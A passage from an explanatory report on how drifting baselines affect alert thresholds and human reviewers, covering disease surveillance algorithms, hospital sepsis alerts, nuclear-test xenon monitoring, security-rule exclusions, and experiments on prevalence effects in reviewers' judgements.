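C1 never raises an alarm, even when cases have more than tripled. C2 raises one on day 3 but stops on day 8, when the outbreak has filled most of its baseline as well. Once a steady rise fills the whole baseline, C2 usually raises no alarm, however steep the rise, because today's count is only six days' growth above the baseline mean. The alarm threshold, three standard deviations above that mean, is about six and a half days' growth.

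A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at finding small increases that last. It adds up how far each count exceeds what is normal. *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance in Tianjin* gives a version of the formula, which can be written as

S = max(0, S_yesterday + (x − μ − kσ) / σ)

Here x is today's count, μ is the expected count and σ is the standard deviation. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and the sum S never drops below zero. An alarm sounds when S exceeds 2.

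With k set to 1 and the expected count fixed at 20, a clinic that goes from 20 cases a day to a constant 26 adds 0.5 to the sum each day and gets an alarm on the fifth day. A three-standard-deviation limit of 32 would never catch this increase. If the clinic instead calculates the mean and standard deviation from the previous seven days, the sum peaks at about 0.6 and is back at zero by the fifth day.

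A longer baseline would absorb the outbreak more slowly, but it would also adjust to seasonal changes more slowly. *FluBreaks*, which looked for flu epidemics in Google search data, notes that a shorter baseline protects CUSUM from seasonal change. Agencies that want a long baseline therefore need another way to adjust for the seasons.

The Farrington Flexible algorithm does this with a regression. Each week, it fits the following model to about five years of weekly counts:

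log(expected count) = θ + β × week + δ(season)

The term θ sets the general level, β is a long-term trend, and δ takes one of ten values depending on the time of year. The algorithm then calculates an upper limit U that the count should exceed only about 0.5% of the time if there is no outbreak. It compares the observed count y with the expected count μ in an exceedance score:

X = (y − μ) / (U − μ)

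An X of 1 or more raises an alarm. If the model expects 20 cases, the limit is 35 and doctors report 41, X is (41 − 20)/(35 − 20), or 1.4. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* explains that X also ranks the flagged diseases, so investigators can start with the largest excess.

Past outbreaks can also raise this baseline. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting*, a study in Ethiopia, included a simpler historical limit, calculated as the mean for that week of the year plus two standard deviations, with past outbreaks left in the data. If the last five years had 20, 22, 18, 21 and 19 cases in a given week, the limit would be 23. If the fifth year had 80 cases instead of 19, the limit would be 86, and a second outbreak of the same size would not raise an alarm.

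The Farrington algorithm reduces this problem by giving unusual weeks less weight. Each week's residual is a standardised measure of its distance from the fitted curve, and a week with a residual of 4 gets one-sixteenth of the normal weight. This works for a sudden outbreak that stands out from the weeks around it, but a slow one may never stand out because the model can fit it as the trend. According to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, the algorithm nearly always fits a trend, whether or not the trend is statistically significant. If an infection grew by 1% a week for five years, it would end up 13 times as common, and the model's baseline would include all of that growth.

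Another option is to freeze the baseline. For *Changes in Health Care Access during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, researchers in Japan used only historical data through December 2019, because the country identified its first COVID-19 case the next month. This kept the pandemic's effects out of the baseline, but it was nearly two years old by the end of the study in October 2021.

The UK Health Security Agency needed a faster method for COVID-19, which had no five-year history. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily version for 316 local authorities in England. Its baseline ran from 56 to 15 days earlier and excluded the latest 14 days as a guard period. An authority got a red rating if cases exceeded the limit on at least two of those 14 days, or were above the expected number on at least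 12.

A long guard period makes the model predict further ahead, which increases its errors. Authorities averaged 216 cases a day, and the typical error was about 40 cases for the first day after the baseline and 103 for the fourteenth. Larger errors require wider limits, which make moderate outbreaks harder to detect. Simms and colleagues could not measure the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, because nobody knew when and where the true increases had occurred.

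Changes in testing also caused problems for the algorithm. At first it adjusted cases for the number of people tested. In March 2021, secondary schools began regular testing with rapid devices, and the number of tests jumped. When testing fell back about a week later, the share of positive tests rose and more authorities turned red. Simms and colleagues attribute this mostly to fewer routine tests on people with no particular reason to take one. They removed the adjustment, and the authority in their example went from red to green. Without the adjustment, though, an increase in testing that finds more mild cases can look like an outbreak.

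### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients within weeks at hospitals using Epic's sepsis model, while the alert threshold stayed fixed. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the weeks by each system's first COVID-19 case.

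| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Over six weeks, the number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many.

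The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were absent. If none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. But their absence could not have added any alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have come from patients who were sicker, or who at least scored as if they were.

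Wong and colleagues did not check which alerts were right, so we cannot tell from their data how much of the increase came from false alerts. COVID-19 patients without sepsis may have scored high, which would be baseline drift. There may also have been more sepsis. In the example of a million cases, even a tenfold rise in real events would add only 9% to the alerts, but sepsis is common enough in hospitals that extra cases could noticeably increase the number of alerts.

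Some of the sepsis was also of a new kind, associated with the COVID-19 virus. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined 431,017 hospital stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. They found this viral sepsis in 1.5% of stays and presumed bacterial sepsis in 7.1%. Mortality from viral sepsis fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study to 14.9% in the last, while mortality from bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, so a correct alert could still prompt the wrong response.

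A change in the mix of patients can change the number of alerts even if no new disease appears. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 13.6% of the predictions made in the first two hours of a hospital stay reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of those made later. If the share of predictions made in the first two hours rose from 10% to 30%, the overall alert rate would rise from about 3.4% to about 5.7%, even if each type of patient scored the same as before.

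### Radioactive xenon and nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, and its organisation runs a worldwide network of stations to detect them. Some stations sample the air for radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test. Nuclear reactors and factories that make isotopes for medical scans release the same gas, so the background level changes when one of these factories opens or closes, even on another continent.

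The stations judge each reading against their own history. A sample with no radioactive xenon is Level A, one with an amount typical for that station is Level B, and one with an unusually large amount is Level C. Kimstrand, Jansson and colleagues, in *Tuning alarm levels for Xenon isotope detection*, give the limit for an unusual amount as

limit = median + 3 × (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the station's readings over the past 365 days. Gheddou and Kalinowski, in *Trends in worldwide background of CTBT-relevant xenon isotopes based on IMS data*, report the results for more than 80,000 samples from 25 stations between September 2012 and August 2018. About 52% were Level A, 43% were Level B and 4% were Level C. They consider even 4% a considerable number for the purposes of the treaty.

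This approach stops a station near an isotope factory from raising an alarm every time the wind changes, but it makes that station less sensitive. If its median is 1 unit and its quartiles are 0.5 and 1.5, the limit is 4, and a reading of 3 from a leaking test is Level B. At a station in Tahiti, where the air is normally clean, a reading of 3 would stand out. Gheddou and Kalinowski warn that xenon from an explosion can be within or below the range of emissions from isotope factories.

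Contamination shifts quartiles more slowly than it shifts a mean and standard deviation. A few very high readings barely move them, and the upper quartile falls among the high readings only once these make up about a quarter of the year's samples. Quartiles are also slow to adjust when the background falls. If a nearby factory closes, the upper quartile can remain among the old, high readings for about nine months, and the limit may stay too high for the cleaner air.

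The Chalk River laboratory in Canada, once the largest producer of medical isotopes, stopped making them in autumn 2016. Gheddou and Kalinowski found that xenon then dropped clearly at stations in Charlottesville, Virginia, and St. John's, Newfoundland. Hoffman and Berg (2018), in *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution*, studied earlier shutdowns. They compared station readings while Chalk River was working normally, while it was fully shut, and while its reactor ran without making isotopes. During the full shutdowns, xenon rose at the European stations, probably because a Belgian producer was making up the shortfall. The Belgian factory's emissions were about 10% higher in a month when Chalk River was not producing than in a month when it was, but this compares only two months.

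The remaining xenon was no easier to interpret after production stopped. Isotope factories irradiate uranium for only about a week, whereas fuel stays in a power reactor for more than a year, so the mix of isotopes from a factory looks more like the mix from an explosion. Hoffman and Berg found that the Chalk River reactor alone, which produced roughly 1% to 5% of the site's emissions, often gave an explosion-like mix too, so screening by the mix alone would have caused many false alarms.

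To test what the station-history limit would miss, Kimstrand and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency simulated two explosions a day in the air over Sweden for a year, each equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. They added the resulting xenon to real 2024 readings from four stations. Their system raised an alarm if a reading passed the limit, if a combination of isotopes was new to the station in the past year, or if the ratios between isotopes suggested an explosion. It caught 72% of the simulated explosions. On the real readings alone, it raised 197 alarms in the year, all but one of them low priority. The researchers doubt that tuning the system could catch the rest of the explosions without too many false alarms, and suggest more stations or a different kind of algorithm. The test was fairly easy because the simulated explosions were in the air, whereas an underground explosion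 might leak only a little of its xenon.

The ratios also drift, because the isotopes from an explosion decay at different speeds as they travel. Liu, Kunkle and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening*, concluded that two of the four ratio limits in use "do not work". One required the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 to be above 5. In their model of an underground explosion, this ratio is 7.9 after one day and 1.3 after two, but the gas may take several days to reach a station. They propose lowering the limit to 1. At Charlottesville, though, more than 5% of the ratios measured over roughly a decade were above either limit, and all of those detections looked civilian when the researchers considered the four isotopes together.

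Using amounts and ratios together can help. Liu and colleagues point to three samples, collected at a Japanese station, that researchers link to North Korea's 2013 nuclear test. The samples' ratio of xenon-133 to a longer-lived form of xenon was normal for the station, but the two amounts, taken together, were outside its usual background.

### Exclusions that outlast their reasons

Security teams adjust for a changed background by hand when they add exceptions, or exclusions, to noisy rules. A rolling baseline eventually drops old readings, but an exclusion stays until someone removes it, even if the harmless program that prompted it is no longer in use.

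Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers of SigmaHQ's rules seldom withdraw exclusions. In their August 2026 study, a program compared 8,234 successive changes to 2,355 rules and counted a change as a new exclusion if the list of things a rule ignored had grown while the list of things it looked for had not. One of the researchers also judged 120 changes by hand without seeing the program's results. He confirmed 83% of the program's exclusions that he could decide on, and the researchers estimate that the program found 91% of all exclusions. He could not decide on 27 of the 120 changes, and nobody else checked his judgements.

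Exclusions built up across many rules, not just a few noisy ones. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up excluding more than they had at the start, and 37 ended up excluding less. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026. The median rule was 492 days old when it got an exclusion, so the build-up did not come mainly from tuning new rules.

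When maintainers did remove an exclusion, they did so within a year in 76% of cases. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and that an exclusion prevents the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider the exclusion. This explanation fits the timing, but they did not test it directly.

The researchers also expected careful maintainers to recheck exclusions on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique. They found no sign of this: 63 of 71 such exclusions (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules that overlapped with others. With only 71 exclusions in the smaller group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

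The study covers a shared collection of rules, not the networks where companies use them, so it cannot show which exclusions were mistakes or whether any attacker benefited. Its results can help reviewers decide which exclusions to check first. About 12% of the exclusions based on file locations were broad and easy for an ordinary program to match, while 18% were narrow and would require special privileges to match.

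One rule in the collection detects programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies of files, which ransomware often does just before it encrypts a computer. Maintainers have added 27 exclusions to the rule. Of these, 24 remain, and the other three were replaced with different spellings of the same exclusions. In October 2022, maintainers excluded everything in the Program Files folders, where Windows keeps most installed software. According to a comment beside that exclusion, users should replace it with the specific programs they run. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

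## How a drifting baseline changes reviewers' decisions

When baseline drift fills a queue with harmless alerts, a smaller share of the alerts are real events, and this can change how reviewers judge the same case. The low-prevalence effect would make them demand more evidence before judging a case dangerous. Other experiments have found the opposite, with people starting to see danger in cases they would once have passed.

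### When a category widens

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% from dot 351 onwards. The students received no feedback on whether their answers were right.

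Levari and colleagues asked students to judge whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, students began to call some purple dots blue, while those who saw a steady mix judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start. The researchers named this shift prevalence-induced concept change, and found it with faces and written proposals too.

| Question | People | Share of clear examples, start and end | What changed |
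|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 50% to 6% | More purple dots counted as blue |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 50% to 6% | More neutral faces counted as threats |
| Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 84 | 33.3% to 4.12% | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

Earlier volunteers had rated how threatening the computer-generated faces looked, and other volunteers had rated the proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really make them itch. Levari and colleagues published the changes as curves and model coefficients, so there is no single percentage for how far each category widened.

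The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and it was about the same size whether the drop was sudden or gradual. In another experiment, some students were told to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, and some of these were also offered a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent people. Both groups still widened the category. Compared with no instruction, the coefficient measuring the effect was about 27% larger with the instruction alone and about 30% smaller with the instruction and bonus. This is weak evidence about stronger incentives, because the bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it.

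The effect also ran in reverse. When blue dots went from 6% to 50%, people stopped calling some of the in-between dots blue.

When reviewers widen what they count as a threat, their reports can understate a real fall in danger. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 clear threats and 300 ambiguous messages a week, and confirms 200 of them: all the clear threats and a third of the ambiguous messages. If clear threats fall to ten and the reviewer starts to confirm half of the 300 ambiguous messages, the total is 160. The weekly report then shows a 20% fall in confirmed alerts, although clear threats have fallen by 90%.

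Whether the wider category is a mistake depends on the task. A face has no true level of threat, so Levari and colleagues could not calculate d′ or count errors. They argue that some concepts should stay fixed. For example, a radiologist should not start finding tumours in healthy tissue just because tumours have become rare.

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen (R) and partly by its rank among the items they have seen (F):

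judgement = w × R + (1 − w) × F

Suppose the purplest dot is at 0 and the bluest is at 1. Suppose also that people average a dot's position on this scale (R) with the share of dots it is bluer than, and say "blue" when the result is above 0.5. A slightly purple dot has an R of 0.45. If the colours are evenly spread, it is bluer than 45% of the dots, so the average is also 0.45 and people say "not blue". If only 6% of dots come from the blue half, the same dot is bluer than about 85% of them, so the average rises to about 0.65 and people say "blue".

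Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report a later experiment by Levari that supports this account. Extending the range of the rare category, which keeps the relative position of ambiguous items constant, reduced or removed the effect. They also note that the theory cannot easily explain why, in judgements of body size, the category seems to widen for women's bodies but not for men's. This difference suggests that what people have learned outside the laboratory also matters.

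In a rival theory, people keep adjusting a criterion. According to the conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, both theories could predict the size and timing of the colour shift in two new experiments. People's ratings of how similar the colours looked also changed with the mix, so the effect may involve more than a change in which answer people prefer.

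### Why people shift in opposite directions

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both kinds of result by repeating the dot task with and without feedback. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. When blue became rare, people who were told after each dot whether they had been right called fewer dots blue, while people who got no feedback called more dots blue. The same reversal appeared with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded.

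The researchers think people track different things depending on whether they get feedback. With feedback, they can see their errors. When targets are rare, most errors are false alarms because most items are harmless, so people try to make fewer false alarms and become more conservative. Without feedback, they can track only how often they say "yes". When that rate drops, they may suspect they have become too strict and start saying "yes" to doubtful items.

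Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of real events and wrongly confirms 20% of harmless cases. If 50 of 100 cases are real, the reviewer misses ten events, raises ten false alarms, and confirms 50 cases in total. If only ten are real, the reviewer is just as accurate but misses two events, raises 18 false alarms, and confirms 26 cases. A reviewer who gets feedback on which decisions were wrong can see the 18 false alarms and has a reason to be stricter. Without that feedback, the reviewer sees only that confirmations have fallen, which can look like a reason to be more lenient.

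When blue dots were rare, feedback also made people miss some obvious targets, including some of the bluest dots. Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggest that some of these misses came from answering too quickly, since people responded faster when targets were rare.

A small neural network that Albrecht and Spektor trained on labelled examples behaved more like people who received feedback. When tested on a set where one category was rare, it recognised only 61% of that category but nearly all of the common one. A system that learns by reducing its errors can do so by favouring the common answer.

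Knowing that the base rate is low can make people stricter even without feedback. In an earlier experiment with blood cells, novices and experts were told how common abnormal cells would be in each block of trials, and both groups were less willing to call a cell abnormal when the stated rate was low. By contrast, warnings in the dot experiment did not stop the category from widening, perhaps because participants were told only that blue dots would become less common, not how rare they would be. People may also need a fairly clear idea of what counts as a target before they can use a base rate.

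The evidence on whether telling people the base rate helps is also mixed in visual search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites two studies in which telling people how likely a target was on each trial did not significantly change the low-prevalence effect. People relied more on how often they had found targets than on what they were told.

The effect also depends on how sharply a category is defined. Most people agree on whether a letter is a T or an L, but they can disagree on where blue ends and purple begins. Without feedback, rarity reliably widens vague categories such as "blue". Results are less consistent for tasks where the right answer is hard to see, such as judging whether two photographs show the same person. One study of that task found a clear liberal shift, another found a small one, and a third found no significant change. Caruso and colleagues note that people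 spotting road hazards became stricter with feedback, but without it they did not become lenient enough to count as widening the category.

### Blood cells

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether professionals respond to feedback and rarity as novices do. Participants judged whether each white blood cell they saw was a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. The analysis covered 25 novices, who had practised until they got 80% right, and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, who examined blood samples as part of their work.

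Each person judged 360 cells with feedback after every answer and 360 without, in random order. In each set, half of the first 120 cells and 20% of the remaining 240 were blasts. Nobody was told the prevalence or warned that it would change. Each cell appeared for two seconds.

The table gives the average criterion in each condition, calculated from the study's regression model. Higher numbers mean people required more evidence before calling a cell a blast.

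| Group and condition | 50% blasts | 20% blasts |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with feedback | −0.04 | 0.55 |
| Novices without feedback | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Professionals with feedback | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Professionals without feedback | 0.48 | 0.43 |

With feedback, both groups became more conservative when blasts became rarer. Without feedback, neither group changed reliably, and the small drops in the table, which are in the liberal direction, could easily be due to chance. Prevalence had little effect on d′, which averaged about 1.6 for professionals and somewhat over 0.6 for novices. At those values, the shifts with feedback would raise misses from about 21% to 30% among professionals and from about 37% to 60% among novices.

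Professionals shifted less than novices, but the more experienced professionals were not clearly steadier than the less experienced ones. Those who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year and those who examined fewer than 500 both became stricter when they received feedback. Each group had only nine people, so a moderate difference between them could have gone unnoticed.

The professionals were also stricter without feedback than with it, at both levels of prevalence. Those who began without feedback started with a criterion of 0.37, whereas novices who did so started near zero. Lyu and colleagues suggest that professionals bring a conservative criterion from workplaces where blasts are rare, although the researchers did not know how common blasts were there. If so, the professionals learned from feedback at 50% prevalence that their usual criterion was too strict for these cells.

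Three specialists supplied the answers that were treated as correct, but they agreed on only 547 of the 748 cells. The researchers used all the cells because they would otherwise have had too few images. Some people may therefore have been told they were wrong about a disputed cell when they had a good case for their answer. Real alerts can be just as hard to label, so an organisation that gives its reviewers feedback has to decide how to handle disputed cases.

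### A criterion that outlasts its setting

The order of the two halves greatly affected the novices' criterion. When half the cells were blasts, the criterion was 0.04 for novices who began without feedback and 0.89 for those who had just finished the half with feedback, where blasts had become rare. At the novices' level of d′, these criteria correspond to missing about 36% and 69% of blasts, respectively.

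The novices did not adjust as they went along, either. Their criterion was 0.83 over the first 60 cells of the new mix and 0.91 over the last 60. Blasts had gone from one cell in five to one in two, but without feedback the novices carried on as if blasts were still rare. Professionals who had feedback first had a criterion of 0.55 in the same position, compared with 0.37 for those who did not. Since the professionals were conservative from the start, it is less clear how much of their 0.55 was carried over.

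A much larger study found the same kind of carry-over in judgements of skin lesions. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used a phone app on which people compete to label medical images. The 803 participants decided whether each lesion was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 images, of which 20% or 50% were melanomas, and participants either received feedback during the block or did not. They could do up to four blocks a day for six days, in random order, and Wolfe compared 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks.

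| Previous block | Criterion in the next block |
|---|---|
| 20% melanomas, with feedback | More conservative |
| 50% melanomas, with feedback | More liberal |
| Either share, without feedback | Little or no change |

The shifts were small to moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. They were about as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the pattern persisted when more than two hours separated the blocks. Wolfe compares the effect to learning a fact, which people do not forget within hours. This persistence is surprising because earlier search experiments suggested that people base their criterion on only the last two or three dozen trials.

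The study provides little evidence about long gaps, because about half of the pairs were no more than 15 minutes apart and none were more than a few days apart. It also tracked the shift through only one further block of 80 images. The participants included many medical students but only one doctor who identified as a dermatologist. Within that range of experience, Wolfe found no sign that more expertise protected people from the effect.

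An alert reviewer's criterion may therefore reflect an earlier job more than the present queue. Someone who learned the work on practice cases, half of them real and all with answers provided, might at first be quicker to call an alert real than a colleague who came from a queue where almost everything was false. If neither gets much feedback in the new job, the difference could last. The experiments do not show whether it would last for months or carry over to a different kind of case.

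### Hip fractures

Experts' and novices' decisions may even shift in opposite directions. In *Hip fracture or not?* (2023), Zhang, Hung and colleagues asked medical staff and students to look for fractures in 50 X-rays. Fractures appeared in 80% of one set and 20% of another. The researchers counted radiologists, orthopaedic doctors and emergency doctors as experts, and everyone else, including doctors in other fields, as novices. Participants got no feedback while they worked.

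| Group | Fractures missed, 80% set | Fractures missed, 20% set | False alarms, 80% set | False alarms, 20% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| Novices | 28% | 25% | 28% | 30% |

When fractures were rare, experts were less inclined to report one, and novices were more inclined to. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts have learned from daily practice how common fractures are, while novices may assume that about half the X-rays should show one. Doctors working outside their own field may also worry more about missing a fracture than about raising a false alarm.

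This evidence is weak. The difference between the groups' shifts was barely significant (p = 0.04), and neither shift was significant on its own. Many people completed both sets, but the main analysis treated their two results as if they came from different people. The sets also shared only 15 X-rays, so part of the difference could come from which X-rays each group found harder.

The researchers excluded anyone who got less than 60% right, which could also have affected the criterion. In the 20% set, a person who reports too many fractures is likely to be dropped for making many errors, while a person who reports hardly any can still score nearly 80%. The exclusion would therefore make both groups look stricter when fractures were rare, which might explain some of the experts' shift but cannot explain why the novices looked more lenient.

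### What to expect from reviewers

Taken together, the experiments suggest the following shifts when real events become a smaller share of what a reviewer sees.

| Reviewer's situation | Likely shift | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every case | Conservative | Strong, across many tasks |
| No feedback, but the reviewer knows that real events are rare | Usually conservative | Moderate, with some conflicting results |
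| No feedback, unknown base rate, vague category | Liberal | Strong for colours, with fewer studies of social judgements |
| No feedback, unknown base rate, fairly sharp category | Small or none | Moderate |
| No feedback, after a spell of rare events with feedback | Stays conservative | Moderate, over hours or days |

Alert reviewers seldom fit into a single row of the table. They usually know that most alerts are false, and they usually hear about wrong confirmations more often than wrong dismissals. Both should make them stricter about confirming alerts. But many of their categories are vague. "Credible threat", for example, lacks the fairly sharp definition that "gun" has even when the picture is blurred. A team that judges conversations might therefore start to escalate milder remarks if explicit threats became rare, especially if it seldom learned what happened afterwards. None of the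 experiments tested this mixture of partial feedback and vague categories, so it is hard to predict whether a particular team would become stricter or more lenient about confirming alerts.

### Getting used to anomalies

Organisations can also change what they treat as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped.

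Engineers had found damage to these rings after several earlier flights. The design did not allow for it, so at first it was a warning sign. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the next shuttle came back safely. They came to expect damage, and slightly worse damage then looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

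A safe return is evidence that an anomaly is harmless, but often weak evidence. Suppose damaged seals cause a disaster on either one flight in ten or one in 1,000. The chance of seven safe flights in a row is 48% if the risk is one in ten, and 99% if it is one in 1,000. Seven safe flights therefore only roughly double the odds in favour of the lower risk. People who watched all seven may have felt that the evidence was much stronger.

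Levari and colleagues found that participants counted more things as threats when clear threats became rare. Normalisation has the opposite effect in Vaughan's account, where people come to see more events as harmless because anomalies keep happening without a disaster. A security team could likewise ignore a strange login after 50 others like it turned out to be harmless.

Reviewers are often right to accept a repeated anomaly. At the Illinois computing centre, about half the alerts in the later period came from legitimate activity, and analysts who investigated each one from scratch would have had no time to investigate attacks. To show that an organisation has normalised a danger, investigators need evidence that it once treated the anomaly as a problem and later accepted it without good enough reason. The exceptions that accumulate in SigmaHQ's detection rules show that anomalies were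 accepted, but not whether the reasons were good enough.

Hindsight makes normalisation easy to find. Investigators start with a disaster and look back for warnings that people tolerated, but they seldom search as hard in organisations where nothing went wrong. Suppose they searched equally hard in both, and found a tolerated anomaly behind 90% of disasters and in 80% of similar organisations that had never had a disaster. Finding such an anomaly would then raise the estimated odds of a disaster by only an eighth.

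Other failures can look like a drifting baseline from outside. A referral threshold that was too strict from the start would keep a dangerous case from the police without any drift. At Kenwood High School, the principal had not grown used to false gun alerts and acted on one that safety staff had already cancelled. Habit contributed to the Challenger launch, but so did pressure to launch and disagreement over the data. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them.

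### Drift in the queue and in the reviewer

The alerts and the reviewer can drift at the same time. In the example of a million cases, suppose a change in the background triples the harmless alerts from 9,999 to 29,997, while the alerts on real events stay at 99. Precision then falls from about 1% to 0.33%.

The table shows what happens if the reviewer's criterion stays the same or moves by 0.5 in either direction, with d′ unchanged. A shift of 0.5 falls between the average shifts of the professionals and the novices who judged blood cells with feedback.

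| Situation | Real events confirmed | Real events dismissed | Harmless cases confirmed | Share of confirmed alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 89 | 10 | 500 | 15% |
| Harmless alerts triple, same criterion | 89 | 10 | 1,500 | 6% |
| Harmless alerts triple, stricter reviewer | 77 | 22 | 480 | 14% |
| Harmless alerts triple, more lenient reviewer | 95 | 4 | 3,780 | 2% |

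The stricter reviewer's shift is the hardest to notice. This reviewer confirms about 560 alerts, down from 590, and nearly the same share of them are real. A manager who sees only the confirmed alerts would think little had changed, even though the reviewer now dismisses more than twice as many real events. Compared with a reviewer whose criterion stayed the same, the stricter one makes about 88 fewer wrong confirmations for each additional real event missed. The shift is worthwhile only if a missed event is less than 88 times as bad as a wrong confirmation.

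A more lenient reviewer would be easy to spot, because confirmed alerts would rise more than sixfold. The people who receive them would probably complain, which might push the reviewer back towards a stricter criterion.

Lack of time could do more damage than either shift. At one minute per alert, the tripled queue takes about 502 hours to review instead of 168. If the team still has only 168 hours and reads a random third of the alerts, a reviewer with an unchanged criterion would confirm about 30 real events, and the stricter reviewer would confirm about 26. If the team rushes through the whole queue instead, d′ might fall, and the figures in the table would then be too optimistic.

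How far working reviewers shift is still unknown. The experiments with blood cells, skin lesions and hip fractures used fixed sets of images, and none followed people reviewing live alerts while the background changed. At least 20% of the cases in those experiments were real, compared with 0.33% of the alerts in this example, and the researchers changed the share of real targets without adding to anyone's workload. The hospital study from the first COVID-19 wave measured the rise in sepsis alerts but not how staff judged them. A useful field study would need to record reviewers' decisions before and after a measured change, and establish which of the alerts they dismissed were real.

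The reviewer's stricter criterion could also outlast the drift that caused it. Suppose the background returns to normal and harmless alerts fall back to 9,999, but the reviewer gets too little feedback to relax it. The reviewer would then confirm 77 real events and about 160 harmless cases. About a third of the confirmed alerts would be real, twice the share before the drift, but the reviewer would still dismiss 22 real events instead of ten.

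## How thresholds and reviewers are checked and corrected

Real events are too rare for an organisation to judge its alert process by the ones it misses. A school district may go ten years without anyone bringing a gun to school, and over that time it would have no missed guns on record even if its cameras were off. Managers have to look for mistakes in other ways, such as rechecking old decisions or testing reviewers on cases with known answers.

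### What a clean record can show

If a failure happens in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains its use for side effects that no patient in a drug trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, since the rule assumes that someone would have noticed a failure.

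If an auditor checks 3,000 of the 989,902 unflagged cases in the example of a million cases and finds no real events, up to one unflagged case in 1,000 could still be real, which would be about 990 missed events. The detector caught 99, so its hit rate could be as low as 9%. It actually missed only one event, but to show that it missed no more than ten, the auditor would have to check about 250,000 cases, which would take more than 4,000 hours at one minute each.

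Missed events are much easier to find among dismissed alerts than among unflagged cases. The reviewer's 9,509 dismissals include about ten real events, or one in 960, so an auditor would find one for every 16 hours of work, compared with about 16,500 hours among unflagged cases. If the auditor checked 3,000 dismissed alerts and found no real events, the upper limit would be about ten missed events instead of 990.

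The auditor is also looking for very rare events, and may miss them for the same reasons the reviewer did. Mixing known real events into the sample and hiding the reviewer's decisions would show how often the auditor misses them.

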